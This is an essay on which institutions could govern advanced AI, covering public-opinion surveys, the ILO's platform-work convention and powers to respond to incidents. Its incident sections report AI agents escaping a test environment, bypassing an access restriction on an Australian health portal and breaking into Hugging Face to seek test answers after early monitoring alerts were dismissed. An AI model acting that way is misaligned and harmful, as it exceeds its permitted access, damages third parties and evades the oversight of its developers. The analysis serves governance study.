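The polling company Morning Consult asked 1,048 American adults on 6 May 2026 whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results as the percentage who trusted each group minus the percentage who did not. AI companies scored -14, law enforcement -16 and the federal government -28. Only respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores. The list of groups did not include the UN or the armed forces.

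Companies thus came out ahead of the federal government, as they had in 2018, which doesn't fit the assumption that the public would like the state to take over. But opinions of the companies varied widely with income. People earning at least $100,000 rated them +11, while those earning less than $50,000 rated them -22.

### Opinion in other countries

The largest international study is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Respondents said whether they agreed that each of several parties should regulate AI systems:

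- International law and regulation: 76 percent agreed.
- Industry, government and existing regulators together: 71 percent.
- The government or existing regulators: 69 percent.
- The industry that develops or uses AI: 65 percent.
- A dedicated, independent AI regulator: 64 percent.

A majority in every country supported international regulation, but this is not necessarily a strong endorsement of a global agency, because people could agree with all five options and many must have done so. They also had little knowledge to base their answers on, since 83 percent did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country.

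For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, showing them pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asking which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. Varying these features let them estimate how much each one mattered to people.

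Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They preferred international to national regulation by only about 3 points, and governments to companies by a similar margin. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Support for international regulation was therefore weakest in the two countries that a global body would most need to inspect. The preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare, which the UN's Scientific Panel is not allowed to address.

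Gillespie and colleagues also asked how much confidence people had in different entities "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". People had the most confidence in universities and healthcare institutions. In advanced economies, 64 percent had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies and 58 percent in their own government. The figures in emerging economies were 84 and 65 percent. Only 26 percent of people in advanced economies had high confidence in their government. The list of entities did not include the UN or the armed forces.

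Public trust in particular powers to regulate AI varies with the countries polled. In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*). Between February and May 2026, Pew put the same questions to 13,696 adults in 12 other, mostly middle-income countries. There, China came first with 43 percent, followed by the United States with 35 percent and the EU with 34 percent (*Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?*, 2026).

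These figures show that a survey of mainly rich countries can give a misleading picture of world opinion. China was the most trusted of the three in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the Philippines was the only one of the 12 countries where people trusted the United States more than both of the others. Because the surveys covered different countries, the figures do not show that trust in China rose.

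People's trust in foreign powers to regulate AI partly reflects how much they like those powers. In Peru, Pew Research Center found that 57 percent of those with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 percent of those with an unfavourable view. Pew found similar gaps for all three powers.

### Why the results do not add up

The pollsters asked about different jobs, so the institution a group trusted most in one survey, such as the military for the American public, isn't necessarily the one it would trust most for another job. Someone might trust the Pentagon to build a secure model because it is good at keeping secrets, and for the same reason not want it to regulate everyone else's models.

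None of the surveys separates the five functions of a steward. "Regulate" covers at least setting standards and enforcing rules, and "manage" is even vaguer. Nobody asked respondents who should inspect data centres or decide which safety research gets money, the jobs for which an international inspectorate and DARPA, respectively, have their best claims.

Trust at home is also a poor guide to acceptance abroad. Gillespie and colleagues found that between 65 and 90 percent of people in each of six countries, including China, had confidence in their own government's development and use of AI. Yet in 2025 only 13 percent of American adults and 7 percent of Japanese adults told Pew Research Center that they trusted China to regulate AI. Likewise, the American public's confidence in its own military gives a Chinese or Pakistani official no reason to accept that military as a steward.

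Even among Americans, trust in the United States to regulate AI may depend on who is in office. In the same poll, taken a few months into Donald Trump's second term, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to do so, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Stewardship is meant to outlast an election, so support that depends on the president's party is not a very secure basis for it.

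### From trust to legitimacy

Public trust in a body does not establish that it has the right to decide, and most of these surveys do not even measure whether people believe it has that right. A patient may trust a doctor far more than the health minister without thinking that the doctor has the right to close a hospital. Drivers who have a low opinion of the traffic police still accept that an officer has the right to stop their car.

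People can also want a regulator they do not much trust. Two-thirds of Americans told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation of AI, although the federal government had the lowest score of any group in the Morning Consult poll. They may trust the companies too little to leave them unregulated. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses survey data from 2023, found that people who trusted AI companies less were more likely to support regulation.

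Trust has practical value. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences, and a steward with few inspectors would depend heavily on voluntary compliance. Distrust can also lead a country to abandon a technology. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* gives the example of Germany, which closed its nuclear power plants because of public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. If most of the people under a steward distrusted it, that would be a strong reason to choose another, even if its engineers were excellent.

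Popularity is poor evidence that a body would do the job well. IPS Journal reports that by 2020 only 27 percent of Americans thought genetically modified foods were safe. In one survey, about 88 percent of scientists thought they were. A regulator that followed the evidence would have judged these foods correctly but been unpopular. The institutional integrity that Buchanan and Keohane ask for also depends on how a body behaves, and a body can break its own rules for years while keeping a good reputation.

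Some bodies may be popular partly because they have little power. Zhang and colleagues note that the neutral scientific organisations researchers trusted most had only a small role in managing AI. People risk little by trusting a group of physicists or independent experts who cannot take anything away from them. If those experts could withdraw a chatbot that millions of people use every day, some of its users would probably trust them less.

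Still, the preference for independence appears in too many surveys to dismiss, including the scores for scientific bodies in 2018 and 2019 and Americans' choice of outside experts in 2026. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports on a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain.

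This preference counts against letting companies police themselves and against a steward that takes orders from a president or defence ministry. It gives some support to a regulator that answers to a legislature and the courts, and to a UN panel whose members do not represent their governments. It does not support stewardship by the UN as a whole, because an assembly of governments is not independent of them.

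### A more useful survey

A better survey would name the same candidates in every country, including the United States and China, and include separate questions about each function. It would also describe each candidate's powers and record before respondents give an opinion, because about one in five of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents answered "don't know" for less familiar organisations, and others may have been guessing.

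It would also ask people about a decision that goes against them. In one scenario, a body orders a company to withdraw the chatbot respondents use at work, and will not publish all of its evidence. Each respondent would be told, at random, that the order came from their own government, the UN, a foreign security agency or a panel of independent experts, and would then say whether the company should obey. Because only the name of the body would differ, differences between the groups' answers would show how much authority people were willing to grant each one. If American and Chinese respondents both accepted an unwelcome order from the same institution, that would be much better evidence of its acceptability than a high trust score.

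## Security risks alone, or automation and work as well?

People who tell pollsters that an international body should regulate AI may be thinking of engineered viruses, job losses or both. A steward with a narrow mandate would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as bioterrorism or an AI system that escapes human control. One with a wide mandate would also deal with AI's effects on jobs and incomes, and with poorer countries' access to the technology.

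The steward's remit affects which candidates look suitable. An intelligence agency is a much more plausible steward if the remit covers only security risks than if it also includes automation and work, while the UN already has organisations that work on employment and development.

### The case for catastrophic risks only

Even governments that agree on little else mostly agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons, but they disagree about how easily employers should be able to dismiss staff and who should pay for retraining. If one treaty covered both subjects, a country that disliked the labour chapter might reject the whole text, even if it would have accepted the rules on biological weapons alone.

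A steward limited to security risks could also focus on hiring the scarce and expensive biologists and machine-learning engineers who can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

It would also be easier to check whether a steward had succeeded if it handled only security risks. Outsiders can find out whether a developer ran the required tests and reported an incident on time. Inequality depends on taxes, schools, interest rates and much else, so a steward responsible for it could take credit when it fell and blame others when it rose. The advantage of a security remit is limited, though, because nobody can observe a pandemic that a steward prevented. The checks would show that people did the required work, but not whether it made anyone safer.

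Someone also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines one as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Under that definition, a million people losing their jobs to AI would not count. That limit may be sensible for a safety law, but it settles a political question about which harms matter most.

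### What the Security Council left out

In October 2026 a former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, criticised the Security Council's September meeting on AI. The briefing dealt with the danger of losing control of AI agents but left out lost jobs, discrimination by algorithms and unequal access to computing power. The author thinks these harms can be just as serious, and people already suffer from them. Many Council members said that their work should not intrude on other UN agencies, and the author fears this will leave nobody in charge.

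The list of speakers was narrow as well. Apart from the member states' representatives, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. No women spoke, and neither did anyone from civil society or the developing world.

This criticism is a little unfair to the Council, since few people would want it to use sanctions or military force against unemployment. The criticism applies better to a new agency, whose founders can choose its task. The author wants such an agency to consider AI's effects on people when it evaluates models. Countries could meet its standards through different laws, as they do under the OECD's treaty against bribery, as long as the results were comparable. One government might protect displaced workers with generous benefits and another with retraining.

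The article also argues that governments can create institutions quickly when they concentrate on the problem at hand. Its examples include the International Energy Agency, created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, created in 1989. But these are better examples of institutions that started with a narrow mandate. The task force dealt only with money laundering until 2001, when it took on terrorist financing. By then it had staff, methods and a reputation.

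The author also argues against a wide mandate by comparing AI with banking. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members send officials with roughly the same job, but no such group exists for AI. An agency with a wide mandate would have to choose between labour ministers, intelligence chiefs and technology regulators, or invite them all and hope they could agree.

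### A separate task for each agency

Autonomous weapons belong to arms control, police use of facial recognition to human rights, and poor countries' lack of AI to development. Officials who know one of these fields rarely know the others. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* proposed in late 2023 that each existing UN agency deal with AI in its own field, as an alternative to a global AI agency without a specific mandate. Officials from different fields would then not need to work on AI together.

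Nabil suggests the UN start with voluntary frameworks and less divisive civilian subjects. For instance, the International Telecommunication Union could do more on technical standards, and other agencies could advise governments that have few AI experts. Nabil accepts that some problems may eventually need a new institution.

Under the proposal, the UN would cover a wide range of issues while each agency took on a narrow task, which is quite an attractive combination. However, Nabil also doubted that governments could agree on long-term AI risks, because scientists disagreed about them. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave governments an actual event to discuss.

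The same general-purpose model can also be used in different fields, to screen job applicants, write malicious code or answer questions about viruses. Each agency could regulate the model's use in its own field while none examined the model itself.

### How the International Labour Organization works

Nabil's approach is easiest to judge in the field of work, because the UN has an agency for it, the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919. Unusually, each of the ILO's 187 member states sends four delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers.

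Delegates vote individually under the ILO constitution, so a country's union delegate can support a treaty that the government opposes. Governments must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. If a government names only one of the two, that delegate may speak but not vote, which makes it harder for the government to bring only the side it prefers.

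The conference can adopt a convention, which is a treaty, or a recommendation, which is not binding. Either needs two-thirds of the votes. Each government must then put a convention before its legislature or other competent authority within 18 months. If that authority refuses, the country only has to report from time to time on its own law and on what is preventing ratification.

In Scharpf's terms, this gives the ILO more input legitimacy on questions of work than almost any other candidate. A union of delivery riders can hope to influence a vote there, whereas in the General Assembly it could only lobby governments. The system does less for people who have no organisation to represent them, and these may well include people who have just lost their jobs to machines.

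### The treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the ILO's conference adopted Convention No. 193, which covers work people get through digital platforms, such as food delivery, taxi driving or labelling data. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) cites a World Bank estimate that 435 million people earn money this way. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The American and New Zealand governments voted against, and National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) reports that the British and Indian governments abstained.

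The ILO's convention on platform work took a long time. The law professor De Stefano (2026) mentions in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* having written the ILO's first paper on the subject in 2016. An expert meeting in 2022 ended without conclusions, according to Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*. The ILO's governing body put the subject on the agenda in 2023. At the first round of negotiations, in 2025, delegates agreed on only about 15 percent of the text. They finished the convention a year later but ran out of time for the recommendation meant to explain how to apply it.

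The convention will come into force 12 months after two countries ratify it, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027. In September, BWI's *Mauritius* reported that unions there were still pressing the government to ratify.

Three articles deal with automated management, meaning software that does the work of a boss. Platforms must tell workers, before they start, about any automated system that monitors or evaluates them or generates decisions about their work. Governments must ensure that platforms use these systems responsibly and in line with basic labour rights, including the right to organise and protection from discrimination. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. For example, a rider whose app offers fewer deliveries could ask whether a customer's complaint was the reason. If the platform withholds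 pay or closes the account, the rider can also ask for a review.

The convention requires "appropriate human involvement" in these explanations and reviews, but sympathetic readers already disagree about what that means. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision. Labour Review calls the phrase a vague replacement for a clearer duty of human review. This worry seems justified, since a company could have one employee approve hundreds of automated suspensions a day and claim to have met the requirement. A country that ratifies the convention can prevent this by writing a stricter rule into its own law.

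### Who is outside it

The convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and those countries can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they consult both sides and give reasons. It guarantees a minimum wage only to platform workers who are employees, and governments need only consider one for the self-employed.

The convention doesn't cover people in ordinary jobs, even though a warehouse worker may get shifts and targets from software very like a delivery app's. Bot Populi's *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, written from a union's point of view, contrasts this with the Australian state of New South Wales, which changed its safety law to cover risks from "digital work systems" for all workers.

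For a steward of automation, the convention's biggest gap is that it covers machines that manage people but contains little on machines that replace them. Suppose a platform replaces its human translators with a cheaper language model. The translators had a right to know about the software that ranked them, but the convention gives them no right to retraining, and they get unemployment benefit only if other workers with the same employment status do. The convention does not mention AI by name, but the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that it covers automated systems that use AI.

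The negotiators also disagreed over access, which is a problem for AI testers too. In 2025 the workers' side proposed a right to see the source code behind the algorithms. Bot Populi reports that American employers were angry enough to urge their government to stay in the ILO just to oppose the proposal. The final text contains no such right and directs governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

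Spanish law requires employers to tell workers' representatives about the rules their algorithms follow, but people have made little use of it because unions and labour inspectors lack the skills to deal with the software. A labour agency that takes on AI will therefore need engineers as well as access to this information, and the security bodies want some of the same engineers.

The ILO is badly placed to hire them. Its head, Gilbert Houngbo, won a second term in November 2026 and called AI's transformation of the labour market the key challenge. But Reuters' *UN labour agency chief Houngbo wins second term* adds that the ILO may have to cut staff because the United States has withheld payments.

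### What the founding texts cover

The table compares the tasks set out in each candidate's main text, with a dash where the text sets no specific task. For American security agencies, that text is the White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency work on deploying frontier models securely. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises the order's aims as mainly innovation, cybersecurity and protecting American technology from foreign adversaries.

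| Candidate and text | Misuse | Loss of control | Weapons | Jobs | Access for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA: AI Forge report | Research on resisting attacks | Research on control | Serves the US military | – | – |
| US security agencies: June 2026 order | Cyberattacks | Possibly, through model evaluations | Defence of military networks | Cybersecurity hiring | – |
| Security Council: UN Charter | If a "threat to the peace" | If a "threat to the peace" | If a "threat to the peace" | – | – |
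| UN Panel and Dialogue: resolution 79/325 | "Non-prescriptive" reports and talks | Reports and talks | Excludes military AI | Reports on the economy | A theme of the Dialogue |
| ILO: constitution | – | – | – | "Industrial life and labour" | Advice on labour law only |
| New agency: Call for Control | Standards; might "enable verification" | Meetings when models cross thresholds | – | – | Expertise and trusted testing |
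| World AI Cooperation Organization: treaty | Shared rules and standards | – | Civilian AI only | Training | Main purpose |
| Developers: White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Monitoring of models' behaviour | Chemical and biological dangers | – | – |
| Coalition: Paris declaration | Common evaluations | Evaluations and shutdown | Misuse of AI for weapons | – | Public test results |

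Jobs are the most neglected of the five subjects. Most of the texts do not cover them, and the ILO, which can write binding treaties about them, has no mandate to test models. The Panel and the Dialogue come closest to a broad mandate, but they can only report and discuss. This fits the suspicion that states accept a broad mandate most easily when the body has little power to carry it out.

A body can also do less than its written mandate suggests. The veto limits how the Security Council can use its broad powers. The Super Intelligence Force's mandate lists more subjects than the June order, but the force has no known powers over developers.

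### Evidence that would help to choose

The main fear about wide mandates is that they dilute safety work, and the international AI summits offer some support for it. The first summit, held in Britain in 2023, concentrated on safety. By February 2025, when France was the host, the agenda also included jobs, the environment and access to AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and Britain complained that it did not deal adequately with national security. But a summit has no permanent testing staff who could be distracted by new subjects. The Trump administration also disliked AI regulation in general, so it might have refused a narrower text too.

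Bodies with permanent staff would be a better test. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias and discrimination from its scope, so researchers could check whether it then tested models sooner or got developers to fix more problems. They would have to allow for changes in its budget and in the models. An agency that expanded from safety into employment would be even more informative.

The evidence for a wide mandate would come from countries' decisions to join. Poorer countries may see little point in paying for an inspectorate that protects them from rare disasters but does nothing about their lack of computing power. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar problem by offering help with civilian nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The World AI Cooperation Organization's 38 members show that there is demand for access to AI, but not that governments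 would accept inspections in return. A negotiator could find that out by offering access and inspections as a package.

The scope could also be broader for assessing AI than for stopping it. A test of how long an AI agent can work without supervision is useful for studying both loss of control and job losses, so a body that only assesses risks could reasonably cover both. Labour ministries and the ILO could then use its findings without testing frontier models themselves. If the body published its safety tests late because its staff were busy with employment forecasts, governments would have a good reason to separate the two jobs. The power to stop a model needs a stronger justification, which is a good reason to limit it to severe dangers.

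## What each candidate could do about one serious incident

A steward that can stop a dangerous model also has to find out about the danger in time. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how hard that can be. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database, and Australia did not know until September. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt in either case, but both times OpenAI lost control of its system and outsiders had to deal with the results.

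### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off some of their safeguards so that the test would show their full abilities. OpenAI (2026) named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. The agents running on these models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got out onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

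Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself through AI-assisted monitoring, then used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It announced the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had also gone to the police, without knowing who was responsible.

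OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, three days after that announcement. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since accepted that some of the early signs could have led to a quicker response.

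Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly deactivated the prototype, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. It also gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted cyber defenders. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported that the FBI declined to comment, and no charges appear to have followed.

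Other developers besides OpenAI had this problem. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during similar tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident.

### The Australian health portal

In June an OpenAI agent was looking up figures on Australian medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. It came to a restricted area of the statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the agent bypassed the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to a government server. It seems to have reached statistics and file names but no patient records.

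OpenAI discovered this in August, during a wider review of its agents' activity. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing a general public inbox, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. Five days later Services Australia, which administers Medicare, passed the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

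Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman and was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also said investigators would look into why the government's own systems had missed the agent. They are also checking whether it reached the systems of three other public bodies.

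Hugging Face had already found an intruder and disclosed it publicly, so OpenAI was explaining an incident that people knew about. Australian officials had noticed nothing, and might never have found out if OpenAI had kept quiet. In that case, no steward could have helped them, however strong its legal powers.

### The response at the UN

The UN Scientific Panel published its brief on the July incident on 21 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the brief described how the agents had coordinated. The Panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The brief was useful for governments with no experts of their own, but it came more than two months after the break-in.

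Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, told the Security Council two days later that the agents' actions would have been crimes if a person had committed them. He also called for governments to license frontier AI. That is sensible, but the licence would have to cover training and internal testing as well as sales, because the prototype was never going to be sold.

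### Five questions for each candidate

Suppose the Hugging Face break-in happened again under current law. The table shows whether each candidate could demand information from OpenAI, inspect its systems, order it to stop the test, punish it and help the victim.

| Candidate | Demand information | Inspect | Order a halt | Punish | Help the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Only under a contract | Only under a contract | No | Could end its funding | Yes, with experts and repair tools |
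| US government | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, with a warrant | Only through a court | Possibly, but hacking law requires intent | Yes |
| European Commission | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, for the same models | Can withdraw a model from sale | Fines, since August 2026 | No specific power |
| Australian government | Needs American help | Its own servers only | Not in California | Possibly, in its own courts | Yes, at home |
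| Security Council | Yes, without a veto | Yes, without a veto | Yes, without a veto | Sanctions, without a veto | Could order compensation |
| IAEA-type agency | If a treaty allowed it | If a treaty allowed it | Probably not | Could report a country to the Security Council | Warnings and advice |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own staff only | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | What OpenAI agrees to show | What OpenAI agrees to show | No | Could publish criticism | Advice |

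DARPA has money and contracts but no legal power over a company it isn't paying. It could use its agreements to require companies to report incidents. It could also offer the victim practical help, perhaps with automatic repair systems like the ones teams built for its AI Cyber Challenge.

The US government could do far more, though mostly with laws not written for AI. Prosecutors who suspect a crime can demand documents through a grand jury and ask a judge for a warrant to search OpenAI's computers. A conviction would be harder to get, because the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, applies to people who intentionally get into a computer, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. A civil case looks more promising, because Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving intent. The decision to let the test continue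 after the June alert would probably matter a great deal in that case.

No federal law gives officials a general power to make a developer stop testing a dangerous model. A judge could issue an injunction, but in July the break-in was over before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

California has the American law closest to the subject. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply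 to OpenAI's break-in. Even if it had applied, it would have done little for Australia, because the report goes to an office in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it.

The European Commission's power to fine developers took effect in August, just after the Hugging Face incident. Constantin points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype, which took most of the actions in the incident, presumably because OpenAI never put it on the European market. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol.

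Australia is in the position of most countries, with a victim at home and the developer abroad. Its investigators can examine their own servers, but they would have to ask the United States for help under a treaty on criminal evidence to search OpenAI's. Albanese could at least complain to Altman directly and get an answer, which the leader of a smaller country might not be able to do.

The Security Council has used all five kinds of power before. After the Gulf War of 1991 it sent weapons inspectors into Iraq, kept sanctions in place and set up a commission that eventually paid about $52 billion to victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. But the Council would first have to find that a break-in at a software company threatened international peace, which would be hard to justify, and the United States could veto the decision.

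The powers of an IAEA-type agency would depend on a treaty that nobody has written. If governments copied the IAEA's rules, inspectors could examine records and sites in countries that had agreed to inspections, but they couldn't fine a company or shut down its model. The agency might be more useful for passing on warnings. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl explosion until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to promptly notify others, directly or through the IAEA, of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A similar treaty for AI would have required the United States to warn Australia only if American law had also required OpenAI to report the incident to the government.

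OpenAI had the practical power to end the test at any time, but let it continue in June. The main weakness of leaving this decision to a developer is that the people who can stop a test also want its results. METR and Redwood Research began their assessment after the damage, at OpenAI's invitation. Even evaluators already inside the company could only have questioned the June decision.

### If the developer's country refuses to cooperate

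Suppose the same agents attack Hugging Face, but their developer is in a country whose government won't hand over evidence or let anyone in. Hugging Face could still defend itself, since it contained the July intrusion before it knew where the agents came from. American officials and DARPA could help it just as well.

Nobody might ever know who was responsible for such an incident. Hugging Face learned who was responsible for its break-in because OpenAI told it. Without OpenAI's admission, investigators might have been unable to tell whether the break-in was a runaway test or an attack by criminals or a foreign intelligence service. That uncertainty could be more dangerous than the break-in, particularly if the victim were a defence ministry deciding whether to retaliate.

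Most of the American government's powers would also be much weaker. A subpoena or warrant would be useless, so officials would have to rely on spying or help from allies. They could still bar the developer from American markets, restrict its chip supply and charge its employees. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but none has stood trial. Chip controls might slow the developer's next model, but they would not stop one already running. The European Commission could threaten to withdraw the developer's models from sale, but this would matter only if the developer wanted European customers.

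The change could help the Security Council. If the uncooperative country had no veto and no protector among the permanent members, the Council could order it to open its laboratories and impose sanctions if it refused. If the country were China, however, it could veto any such measure, as the United States could.

An IAEA-type agency would have no rights in a country that had never joined. If a member country shut inspectors out, its refusal would at least warn the other members. Outside evaluators would probably get no access. The developer could still stop its own model unless it had published the weights, in which case other people could keep running their copies.

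### What the United States and China have agreed

Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington in the same week as the Security Council meeting. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account of their agreement on AI. The two countries set up a dialogue about its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. The Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) is almost the same, but still calls the technology artificial intelligence.

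The published commitments do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or provide for inspections. The channel is meant for sharing information, which could still be valuable. Logogram's July proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, warned that without such a channel one country could misread the other's malfunctioning AI system and the situation could escalate. If OpenAI's agent had got into a Chinese ministry instead of an Australian statistics portal, American officials would have wanted a quick and credible way to explain that it was an accident.

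But they could have explained it only after OpenAI told them, and OpenAI did not discover the Australian breach until about two months after it happened. An incident channel between governments depends on each government's ability to learn about incidents at home. China has started to prepare for this, at least on paper. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

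It is unclear whether the incident channel is working, and neither government appears to have announced that it is. Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, still described the channel as something the talks aimed to establish, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.

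A direct line between governments is no use if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Whether either power can be bound

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its AI work to China, because the United States was at least a year ahead. In Shenzhen he rejected any form of "globalist regulation". Before the summit he had said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

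China has refused less in public. Xi said in Washington that AI must always stay under human control, and Chinese diplomats have asked for global rules, though only ones adopted by consensus. But China has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

Nobody can force either government to accept a steward, but the two could bind themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1987, when they agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. They eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles, but in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it. Such an agreement can do a lot of good, but it lasts only while both governments think it is worth keeping.

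Outsiders can bind the companies more easily, at least on the models they sell. European law applies to those models in Europe, regardless of the White House's view of global governance.

### Existing powers, new laws and consent

Governments can already investigate a break-in, help the victim and let a court decide who should pay. The European Commission can evaluate AI models on the EU market and punish their developers. None of this requires a new institution, and a government that did not use these powers in a serious case could hardly claim that it lacked the legal authority.

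US officials would need a new law to give them the power to stop a dangerous test. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) describes two bipartisan bills introduced in Congress on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act would require some developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene. The FRONTIER Act would require risk management, independent audits and incident reports. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argues for enforceable standards like these because the companies that now make these decisions have the strongest commercial reasons to hurry.

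A kill switch would have been useless in July unless officials had known about the earlier warnings, so a duty to report probably matters more than a kill switch. The reporting deadline would have to be short. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the alert of 27 June, OpenAI could have waited until 12 July to report it, and its agents were inside Hugging Face by 11 July.

California may close part of the gap before Congress does. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. In November the state published recommendations for new laws, including ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

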